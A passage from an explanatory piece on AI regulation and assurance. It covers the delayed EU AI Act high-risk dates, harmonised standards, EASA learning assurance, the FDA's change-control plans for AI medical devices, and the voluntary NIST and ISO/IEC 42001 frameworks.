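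These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act. Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
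| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the EU had published only one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

The European Commission's *AI Act* includes robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport among its examples of high-risk uses. An airline's refund assistant resembles none of the examples, so Article 15 probably won't cover it. The decision against Air Canada is more relevant to the assistant's operator.

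The 2026 regulation also changed the laws on aviation safety and machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

Aviation and medical regulators have begun to adapt their methods to learned software. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published non-binding guidance on machine learning that assists or works with people. It proposes "learning assurance", which examines the training data and the training process where engineers can't trace requirements to code.

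In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Every update creates a new system, which is a weakness of relying on test evidence. An authorised plan addresses this weakness only for changes the manufacturer foresaw.

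NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The NIST framework helps organisations identify and manage risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Neither sets a maximum failure rate. The Princeton group says NIST's frameworks don't fully address agent failures that no attacker caused, and it has asked NIST to match levels of reliability to particular uses, as IEC 61508 does for industrial equipment.
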